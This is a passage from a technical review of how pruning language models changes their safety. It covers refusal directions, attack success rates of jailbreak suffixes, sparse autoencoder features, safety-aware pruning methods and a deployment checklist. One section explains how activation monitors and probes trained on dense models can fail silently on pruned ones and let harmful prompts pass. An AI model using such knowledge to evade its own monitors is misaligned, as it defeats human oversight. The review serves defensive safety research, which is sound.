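This is strong evidence against defences that try to filter out harmful training by blocking a few main directions of change. It is weaker evidence against targeted deletion, because a set of 0.0005% of the weights could be important for one behaviour while contributing almost nothing to those directions.

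Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce broadly overlapping activity inside the models. A narrower difference could still exist within that overlap. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) argues that behaviours can differ in direction even when they use the same neurons. It found that the changes that came with better reasoning lay mostly outside the safety direction but pointed slightly away from safety.

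Model size may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separation in five models with 1 to 7 billion weights, while Orgad and colleagues found the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion and none at 1.5 billion. Neither group ran the other's test on its own models, so applying both tests to the same range of model sizes would show whether separation increases with size.

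## Measurements inside pruned models

Researchers have found many internal differences between pruned models and their dense originals, including sharper attention and shifted activation directions, but they have not yet shown which of these differences change how often a model refuses. The best-supported explanation for changes in refusal is that pruning removes some weights that matter more for refusing than for ordinary text. The idea that light pruning makes a model safer by regularising it has much weaker support. Tools built to read a dense model's activations often still work on a pruned version, but they can fail without any obvious sign.

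### Attention inside jailbreak prompts

Hasan and colleagues first examined attention in LLaMA-2 Chat to explain why the model refused more jailbreaks after light pruning. For each token, every attention head produces weights that add up to 1 and set how much the token draws on itself and each earlier token. The entropy of these weights, like the entropy Hua and colleagues calculated for answers, is low when a few values make up most of the total.

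Attention entropy, averaged over all heads, layers and harmful prompts, fell as sparsity rose to 20%, then levelled off. Sharper attention can't explain the refusals by itself, because at 30% sparsity the pruned model still had sharper attention than the dense model but refused less often.

Their second measure tracks refusals more closely. If $T$ is the set of tokens in the harmful task and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, then

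$$\text{IgnoreJailbreak} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in T,\, j \le i} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}}$$

with both sums also running over prompts, layers and heads. Since each token's attention adds up to 1, this is the average share of attention that the words of the task pay to one another and not to the surrounding template. A word that gives 0.3 of its attention to the drug request and 0.7 to the story about Kevin contributes 0.3.

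The share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. However, the jailbreak experiment tested only four levels of sparsity, including zero, so two unrelated peaks placed at random would coincide a quarter of the time. Pruning also changes many things at once, any of which could affect both attention and refusals. Finally, the measure leaves out the tokens at the end of the prompt, from which the model begins its reply.

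To test whether attention is the cause, researchers could run the dense model with attention weights copied from the pruned one and see whether refusals rise, then do the reverse and see whether the increase disappears. They could also repeat the measurements on Mistral, which did not refuse more after pruning. If its attention to the task rose just as much, that would be evidence against attention as the cause.

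### Perplexity and linear regression

Hasan and colleagues also compared how well the dense model and the 20% sparse model predicted the harmful prompts. When the two models predicted a bare task equally well, the sparse model assigned higher perplexity than the dense model to the same task inside a jailbreak template. They conclude that pruning made the model more sensitive to unnatural text.

Some of this may be general damage from pruning, since the pruned model was also slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. A harmless role-play prompt would have been a useful control. A model can also refuse more prompts without those prompts becoming harder for it to predict. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), a targeted method raised refusals from 55.7% to 93.2% on one set of prompts, while the model's loss on unsafe prompts stayed nearly the same. Its loss on the replies rose for the first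 token of unsafe answers and fell for refusal phrases.

The last evidence for regularisation comes from linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Hasan and colleagues fitted regressions to 1,000 examples with 20, 200 or 1,000 correlated inputs, removed the 30% of weights with the lowest Wanda scores and measured the error on new data. They ran 60 trials in each of 12 settings. Pruning significantly reduced the error in nine settings, made no significant difference in two and increased it in one. Seven of the nine improvements were about 0.3% or less.

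The published errors also don't match the described experiment. With 20 inputs and the lower noise level, standard theory gives an average squared error of about 0.04 before pruning, but the paper reports 1.48 and 3.52. In one pair of settings with 200 inputs, tripling the noise reduced the reported error from 262 to 93. The code or the description probably contains a mistake.

Even if the regression results were correct, they would be hard to reconcile with the perplexity argument. Lower error on new data counts as evidence of regularisation in the regression, but in the language model the evidence is higher error on unfamiliar prompts.

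### Safety weights and ordinary pruning rules

Another explanation is that pruning removes weights that matter for refusing but have little effect on general text. Surveys sometimes present this as established. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that pruning fragments a "safety subnetwork" and cites Wei and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues deliberately chose weights for their role in refusal, so their study doesn't show that an ordinary pruning rule would remove the same ones. The survey also says that pruning disrupts the features behind refusal, citing Hasan and colleagues, who found more refusals after light pruning. The survey's own experiments test only quantization.

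Wei and colleagues did measure how much safety and general capability share the same weights. For each matrix in Llama-2 Chat 7B, they took the 5% of weights with the highest importance scores on refusals, and the top 5% on ordinary instructions. They compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap that Li, Su and colleagues used for ten sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

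Two sets of 100 weights that share 20 have an index of 20/180, or about 0.11. Two random selections of 5% would have an index of about 0.03.

The overlap was lower in the MLPs than in the attention layers. Comparing the main directions in each matrix's output gave the same result. The weights that safety depends on therefore seem to be more specialised in the MLPs.

This could help explain why Hasan and colleagues got their best results by pruning only the attention layers. When the same attention weights support both general text and refusal, a pruning rule that keeps the weights important for general text also preserves refusal. In the MLPs, generic calibration data would protect safety weights less. But this predicts only that pruning attention does less harm, not that it makes a model safer. The comparison is also uneven, because the attention-only version had lost far fewer weights.

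The overlap between the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for general text doesn't show what pruning removes, either. At 20% sparsity, Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of each row, so it would keep a safety weight that just misses the top 5% for general text. A direct test would count how many of the top safety weights are deleted. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) comes closer to this by scoring the weights pruned from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to find those that mattered for safety.

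### Pruning only the parts linked to refusal

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal depends on a few larger components of a model. They used LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a chatbot that answers questions about images. They swapped the activity of one component at a time between harmful and harmless versions of a prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for refusal words changed. The components were attention layers, MLPs and the projector that connects the image encoder to the language model.

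They then pruned the 30 highest-ranked components to 50% sparsity and left the other 51 alone. A judge sorted the replies to 420 harmful prompts:

| Version | Coherent refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Wanda 20%, whole model | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| Wanda 50%, whole model | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| Wanda 50%, top 30 components | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
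| Wanda 50%, random components | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |

Pruning the components linked to refusal did no more harm than pruning the same number at random. This counts against the idea that refusal depends on a few vulnerable layers. However, overlap between the two sets weakens the comparison, because a random set of 30 components would include, on average, about 11 of the 30 most strongly linked to refusal. The experiment also can't rule out damage to individual safety weights scattered through all the components.

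Pruning the whole model to 50% reduced the share of refusals among coherent replies from 39% to 28%. Compliance also fell as a share of all replies, but only because so many replies had become incoherent.

A component can also carry information about harm without being important for refusal. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of Llama-2 Chat's attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads that did this best was less effective at stopping refusals than removing individually chosen weights.

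### Shifts in the refusal direction

Pruning could also weaken refusal by changing how a model represents harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced a simple way to measure this. Researchers record a model's activity on harmful and harmless instructions and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction $r$ in the space of possible activity. They can remove it from any activity $x$ with

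$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* applied this to Llama-2 and Llama-3 models pruned to 50% sparsity. A single direction still controlled refusal in each pruned model. Removing it made the Llama-2 versions comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But the direction had moved. The table gives its cosine similarity to the dense model's direction, where 1 means no change, beside the success rate of attack suffixes:

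| Version | Cosine similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 35% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 24% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 13% |

For the quantized models, the similarity was at least 0.99. The researchers conclude that the shift explains why quantization is safer than pruning, but their results for pruned models show the opposite pattern. In both families, the Wanda version calibrated on refusals had the larger shift but resisted attacks better.

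Some of the shifts may also come from the method, which picks the most effective direction from many layers and token positions. In most of the pruned models it picked a different position than in the dense model, so the two directions come from different stages of processing. The position stayed the same in only one pruned model, which also had the highest similarity, 0.90.

Strengthening the old refusal direction in the pruned models made most attacks less successful. But strengthening a refusal direction would probably make an unpruned model refuse more too, so this result doesn't show that the shift in direction caused the loss of safety.

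Elluru and colleagues found similar shifts in the image-processing parts of two models. They trained a joint dictionary of features on each dense model and its compressed version. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, the two versions shared 92–98% of their features, but the average cosine similarity between shared features was only 0.10 in one model and 0.47 in the other. With 4-bit quantization, the versions shared only 64–76% of their features, but the similarities were about 0.7. The test images covered colour and size, not safety, so the results show only that pruning can preserve a feature while changing its direction.

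### Rare features and sparse autoencoders

Models refuse only a small fraction of requests, so pruning might harm safety by destroying features that are rarely active. Researchers can look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break a model's activity into many simpler parts:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

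The first step turns the activity $x$ into a long list of feature strengths and keeps only the largest few. The second step rebuilds $x$ by adding together the directions of those features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as text about a particular city.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained these autoencoders on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using a middle layer for the main results. They then pruned the models to as much as 60% sparsity, with magnitude pruning or Wanda, and trained new autoencoders on the pruned models. For Gemma 3, each autoencoder had 9,216 features, with up to 64 active at a time. A feature from the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

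More features survived with Wanda. In Llama at 50% sparsity, 71% survived with Wanda and 51% with magnitude pruning. Rare features survived much more often than frequent ones:

| Version | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, pruned | Survival, rarest fifth | Survival, most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64 | 333 | 76% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 64 | 34,020 | 65% | 0.6% |
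| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 410 | 489 | 87% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 96% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 91% | 23% |

Rare features tended to survive pruning better than frequent ones, and this pattern was strong in 15 of 17 comparisons. It appears to contradict the idea that pruning harms safety by destroying rare features. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights shared with many other features, which exposes them more to pruning.

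Rare features may have survived for a more mundane reason. The autoencoders for the dense and pruned models probably started from the same random numbers, since the paper used one starting point as its reference for these comparisons. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. An autoencoder trained on a pruned model should not match the dense model's autoencoder better than that, yet up to 84% of Gemma 3's features matched. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it is active, so rare features may have barely moved from their shared starting point.

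Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to a model's output. Switching off one feature at a time had nearly the same effect for the 100 best-matched features as for the 100 worst-matched. But they appear to have compared the model's normal output with its output after the autoencoder rebuilt the activity. The rebuilding alone introduces large errors, which could easily hide the effect of one feature among thousands.

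The study did not look for features linked to safety, and several of its models were practically unusable after pruning, so it does not show whether pruning destroys the features behind refusal.

### Selective damage or general damage

Pruning might reduce safety only as part of a broader decline, since refusals and general performance mostly fell together in tests by von Rad and colleagues. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* reports that pruned models often do well on tasks that don't require generating text but fail on tasks that do. Refusals are generated text, so general damage could explain part of their decline.

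Calibrating Wanda on refusals instead of ordinary instructions roughly halved the success of attack suffixes against Llama-2 Chat. A general loss of capability can't easily explain this, because the version calibrated on refusals did slightly worse on average on five tests of general capability. Its better resistance therefore came from keeping different weights. This is the strongest evidence for selective damage, although it comes from 100 requests scored by keyword matching.

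A shift in the refusal direction is compatible with this explanation, because removing weights could cause the shift. Regularisation is a separate explanation that applies only to light pruning, and newer models have not shown the improvement it predicts, at least on direct requests.

### Monitoring tools built on dense models

Developers can use autoencoders and probes to monitor a model's internal activity for signs of danger. Retraining these tools for every pruned version takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tested whether the originals still work on pruned models. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found only a slight loss in quality when the original autoencoders were reused, and reported that pruning the autoencoder itself worked about as well as training a new one.

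Borobia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Wanda. A published autoencoder for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variation in the dense model's activity unexplained, and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. But the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, which means it no longer worked as a language model. An autoencoder's accuracy at rebuilding a pruned model's activity is therefore weak evidence that its features still mean the same thing.

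Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, used more demanding tests on four models at 50% sparsity. One test switches off features for an irrelevant trait, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier stops relying on it to predict someone's profession. Another switches off the features for one concept and checks that others are unaffected. These are the results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, where higher is better:

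| Version | Output preserved after rebuilding | Removing an irrelevant trait | Targeting one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

After magnitude pruning, the rebuilding score still looked good, but the other two scores had fallen by 57% and 79%. Even with Wanda, those two fell by 21% and 28%.

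Gupte and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to perturbation energy, the average squared change in a layer's output. SparseGPT is designed to minimise this energy, while magnitude pruning doesn't take it into account. By this explanation SparseGPT should do best, but Wanda did better on most of the tests. The middle layers had the smallest changes of their own but suffered the most damage, probably because errors accumulate from earlier layers.

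This weakness matters for safety because researchers often find signals linked to refusal in the middle layers. In Llama-2 Chat, for instance, the refusal direction came from layers 12 to 14 of 32.

Simple probes carry a similar risk. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that they depend on how one version of a model represents information. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 refusal examples lowered the scores of old probes by 8.1 points, while quantization alone lowered them much less. Pruning may harm old probes more than quantization does, because it moves the refusal direction much further.

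Suppose a monitor measures activity along the dense model's refusal direction. Harmless prompts average 0, harmful ones average 1, and the alarm goes off at 0.5. If pruning preserves the direction's length but reduces its similarity to the original to 0.54, as in one pruned Llama-2, harmful prompts will average only 0.54 on the monitor. Almost half of them could fail to trigger the alarm, even though the pruned model still distinguishes them from harmless ones. A developer can check for this by running a few hundred labelled prompts through the pruned model, and may only need to lower the threshold or retrain the monitor.

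## Trials of pruning methods meant to preserve or improve safety

Pruning methods that take safety into account usually preserve more refusals of harmful requests, or more caution about stereotypes, than ordinary methods at the same sparsity. The gains are often small, and many of the pruned models are still less safe than their dense originals. Removing a few percent of the weights specifically to make a model safer has reduced harmful replies much further, but it can double the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

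Pruning to improve safety has a different aim from compression. It saves almost no memory and succeeds only if the model becomes safer than the original, whereas compression removes a large part of the model and succeeds if the model behaves as it did before.

### Calibrating on refusals

The simplest way to protect refusals during compression is to include them in the calibration data. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, this greatly reduced the success of attack suffixes at 50% sparsity. It also helped against an attack that varies the decoding settings. Without the usual markers around the user's message, that attack succeeded 32% of the time on Llama-2 Chat pruned with ordinary calibration data, 26% when the calibration data included refusals, and 27% on the unpruned model.

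Calibrating on refusals lowered the average score on five tests of general capability by only 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 points for Llama-3. But the researchers used either refusals alone or ordinary instructions alone, never a mixture, which would be the natural choice for a product. They also didn't test harmless requests, so calibrating on refusals may increase over-refusal.

The same researchers tried a repair after pruning. They took the dense model's refusal direction $r$ and strengthened it in one layer of the pruned model:

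$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the matrix. The change amplifies the part of the layer's output that lies along $r$. For Llama-2 pruned with ordinary calibration data, it reduced the success rate of attack suffixes from 24% to about 14%. It also replaces zeros with nonzero weights, so the repaired layer is less sparse. Some of the other published results can't be right, such as an 18.4% fall in an attack success rate that started at one request in 100.

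### Restoring deleted weights

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* restores some pruned weights that are important for refusals. It first switches off attention heads one at a time to find those that most affect the model's response to harmful requests. Within those heads, it scores how important each weight is for refusals and for ordinary replies. It then restores the pruned weights that rank high for refusals and fell just below the cutoff for ordinary replies.

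At 50% sparsity, for example, pruning keeps the half of the weights that matter most for ordinary replies. The method might then restore weights that rank between the top 50% and the top 70% for ordinary replies and are also in the top 35% for refusals.

The researchers tested six vision-language models. These are the average attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests with images:

| Model | Dense | Wanda 50% | After restoring weights |
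|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% |

The repair restores very few weights, about two of every million deleted in Qwen2.5-VL. But only LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral regained all its lost safety, and that result depends on the repair settings. The researchers tried several on this model, and the published figure matches the best result. Another setting gave an attack success rate of 16.0%, recovering only about half of the lost safety.

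The method has had little testing on text-only models. On 100 AdvBench requests, harmful replies fell from 6 to 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 19 for Llama-3.1-8B. These changes are too small to rule out chance.

### Protecting channels when prompts look harmful

Dynamic pruning skips different parts of a model for each batch of prompts. It saves computation but not memory, because all the weights must stay available for the next batch. Patel and colleagues started from Probe Pruning, which runs a few important tokens from the batch a few layers ahead to score each input channel (a column of a weight matrix), then skips the lowest-scoring channels. A jailbreak written as a story might mainly activate channels used for storytelling, so the method could skip the ones needed for refusing.

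Their version, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, stores the average activity of each channel on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. For a new batch, it converts the activity of the channels into shares $p_c$ that add up to 1, and compares them with each set of stored shares $q_c$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The result is zero if the two patterns are identical and grows as they diverge. If the batch is closer to the harmful pattern by a set margin, the method protects the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. The paper's formula for this rule reverses the subtraction, but its description makes the intention clear.

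Suppose a matrix has 1,000 channels and the method prunes 30% of them. It keeps 700 channels whether or not the batch looks harmful, so computation stays about the same. If the batch looks harmful, the method keeps the 300 channels most active on harmful prompts and chooses the other 400 by the usual score.

At 30% pruning, the method raised refusal rates in all three models tested. The paper labels two sets of results as Llama-2 Chat, but one is presumably for Qwen2.5-14B. In one of these sets, the refusal rate rose from 38% to 57%, a relative increase of 50%. The relative increase was 37% in the other set and 13% for Gemma-3-12B.

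The paper reports how often each pruned model made the same decision as the dense one, but it doesn't report refusals of harmless prompts separately. With protection, agreement rose from 62% to 74% for Llama-2 Chat and from 82% to 86% for Qwen. If the method had mainly added refusals of prompts that the dense model answered, agreement would have fallen.

The test prompts were new but came from the same collection as the prompts used to build the stored averages, so the detector may work less well on unfamiliar attacks. It also classifies 20 prompts at once and might miss one harmful request among 19 harmless ones. Patel and colleagues did not test general capability or show that the protected channels cause refusals. The channels most active on harmful prompts may simply be active on most text.

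### A bias term for SparseGPT

Proskurina and colleagues try to stop pruning from making a model more biased. Their method, Debias-SparseGPT, uses pairs of calibration sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be a layer's inputs for the two sentences, and let $\Delta X = X_0 - X_1$. The method looks for pruned weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise

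$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX_0 - \widehat{W}X_0 \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX_1 - \widehat{W}X_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lVert W\Delta X - \widehat{W}\Delta X \rVert_2^2$$

The two terms with a factor of one half keep the layer's output for each sentence close to the original. The remaining term, which is new, preserves the difference between the two outputs.

If correlations between inputs are ignored, a weight's importance is the square of the weight multiplied by $x_0^2 + x_1^2 + 2(x_0 - x_1)^2$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are its input's values for the two sentences. An input with a value of 3 for both sentences gives a multiplier of 18. An input with a value of 3 for women and 0 for men gives 27, compared with 9 without the new term, $2(x_0 - x_1)^2$. The new term makes pruning less likely to remove weights on inputs that distinguish the groups.

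This should preserve the dense model's treatment of each group, whether or not that treatment is biased. These are the results for two of the nine models after pruning one of every four consecutive weights. The UnQover and BBQ columns show how often the model correctly declined to choose between people:

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | UnQover | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 6.99 | 63.2% | 30.1% | 76.4% |
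| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 8.17 | 59.1% | 35.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Debias-SparseGPT | 8.19 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | 7.14 | 68.7% | 73.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 7.92 | 67.4% | 70.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Debias-SparseGPT | 7.92 | 67.7% | 74.4% | 86.6% |

Compared with SparseGPT, the new term barely worsened perplexity or knowledge. UnQover scores improved in all nine models, by 25 points in Llama and by 0.2 to 5.2 points in the others. BBQ scores rose in five models and fell in four, although the paper claims that all nine improved. CrowS-Pairs scores changed little in most models.

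Llama's jump to twice the dense model's score is probably not typical, and preserving the dense model's behaviour can't explain it. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence in its answers to these questions was so low that pruning could easily change them. With unstructured pruning, the gain was about 8 points at 25% sparsity and only 1 point at 50%.

The damage from 2:4 pruning was harder to repair. The bias term in Debias-SparseGPT lowered Qwen's UnQover score from 28% to 25%, compared with 73% for the dense model. Adding 256 ordinary conversations to the calibration data helped more than the bias term did, raising the scores to 42% for SparseGPT and 47% for Debias-SparseGPT.

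Both measures give better scores for declining to choose, so testing the pruned models on questions that the text clearly answers would show whether they had become better at recognising missing information or just more reluctant to answer.

The method also led to fewer harmful replies than SparseGPT on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the calibration sentences contained no requests. The rate fell from 26.5% to 19.0% for Llama, from 51.0% to 42.5% for Vicuna and from 5.5% to 2.5% for Qwen. The paper gives no figures for the dense models, so it is unclear how much of the lost safety the method restored.

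Reducing one kind of bias may not reduce another. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Down Bias* that pruning a model to remove racial bias from financial decisions did little to reduce bias in commercial transactions. The evidence from Debias-SparseGPT is more encouraging. When Qwen was pruned with the 2:4 pattern, calibrating on only the sentence pairs about religion gave a better average across religion, nationality, race and gender than calibrating on all the pairs.

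### Pruning to remove harmful behaviour

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* describes a method that removes about 3% of a model's weights to make it safer. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model unsafe prompts and use a classifier, Llama Guard 4, to sort its replies into safe and unsafe. Keep 32 varied examples of each, with replies of up to 50 tokens.
2. Compute Wanda scores on the unsafe replies and again on the safe ones, ignoring the prompts. This needs no gradients, so it takes much less memory than training.
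3. Divide each weight's unsafe score by its safe score, and use the highest ratios in each matrix to rank the matrices.
4. Delete 10% of the weights in a high-ranking matrix, recompute the scores, and repeat until 3% of the model's weights are gone.

The ratio has an odd consequence, because the size of the weight appears in both scores and cancels out:

$$\frac{|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2}{|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{\text{safe}} \rVert_2} = \frac{\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2}{\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}} \rVert_2}$$

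All the weights on one input get the same ratio, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method therefore finds inputs that are more active during unsafe replies, rather than individual harmful weights.

A greedy version always prunes the matrix with the highest score. A slower version uses beam search. At each step, it tries five further cuts on each of five partly pruned models and keeps the five results that best preserve safe replies while making unsafe ones less likely.

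The researchers compared both versions with three alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Circuit breaking trains it to produce random text in place of harmful content. The last alternative is a long prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2:

| Version | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Conversation score, 1–10 |
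|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning, greedy | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Pruning, beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The greedy version of the pruning method reduced harmful replies to 1.67% in 455 seconds. The beam search version reduced them to 1.17% but took 2,457 seconds, or about 41 minutes. The paper's summary combines the lower rate with the shorter time, reporting a reduction to 1% in 455 seconds.

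Refusals of harmless requests doubled, which is a serious drawback. But refusals of harmful requests rose more, widening the gap between the two rates from 33 to 47 percentage points. The model seems to have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse overall.

The results for larger models are more convincing in one respect, because the researchers didn't adjust their settings for these models. They appear to have chosen the settings for Mistral-7B using the same test that produced the main results. With beam search, the share of harmful replies fell from 24.2% to 4.33% for Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, and from 15.8% to 3.83% for the larger Mistral-Small. Over-refusal rose by about 8 points in each, and conversation scores fell by about 1 point.

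Side effects varied more across other model families. Over-refusal rose from 43% to 65% for Gemma-7B but fell from 43% to 24% for a Llama-3 model that further training had made less safe.

Beam search also made Mistral-7B more resistant to four automated jailbreaks that were not used in the pruning. Their success rates fell from 46–54% to 1–22%. The safety prompt worked better against three of the four, but its 775 extra tokens slow down every request.

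The comparison with training is less informative. The pruning data came from Mistral's own harmful replies, while DPO training made only one pass through a general safety dataset. Circuit breaking made Mistral-7B refuse every harmless request in one test, yet gave it the best conversation score in another. It also did not reduce harmful replies in the two larger models. These inconsistent results suggest a problem with the setup or scoring.

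The scoring may also favour pruning. The researchers used Llama Guard 4 both to choose the examples for pruning and to judge the final replies, although it missed 31% of harmful content in its developer's tests. They also counted a reply as safe if it contained words such as "illegal" or "unethical". Under that rule, a reply from the pruned Qwen2.5-VL in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* would count as safe, even though it explained how to commit investment fraud after calling it illegal and unethical.

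### Protection after further training

None of these trials fine-tuned a protected model afterwards, although developers often adapt small models to their own data. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, training on harmful examples undid much of the targeted deletion. Retraining a pruned model to recover its performance ("healing") can also leave its refusals weak if the training data contains no refusals.

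*Antidote* (2024) describes a method that prunes a model after fine-tuning, deleting the weights most important for harmful content. That fine-tuning can't undo the pruning because it happens first, but anyone with access to the weights could still train the model again and possibly undo it.

### Checks before deployment

These results justify several checks before a developer releases a pruned model:

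- Test the exact version that users will get, after any healing, fine-tuning or quantization, and test it again after every later change.
- Run the dense model and a 4-bit version on the same prompts. When Elluru and colleagues gave a vision-language model harmful prompts, the 4-bit version refused coherently 34% of the time and gave broken replies 2% of the time. Both figures were 22% after Wanda removed half the weights. If the 4-bit version is small and fast enough, there is little reason to prune.
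- Report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, as Dhoka and colleagues recommend. Some of the harmless requests should come from the product's own subject, such as finance.
- Include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.
- Use test prompts from a different source than the calibration data, a rule that one trial in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* broke.
- Sort replies into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and broken text, then check a sample by hand. The automatic judge used by von Rad and colleagues had trouble with jailbreak replies in unusual formats, such as text without punctuation.
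- Compare individual answers with the dense model's, as well as averages.
- Use enough prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to $n$ independent prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 prompts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a single harmful reply.
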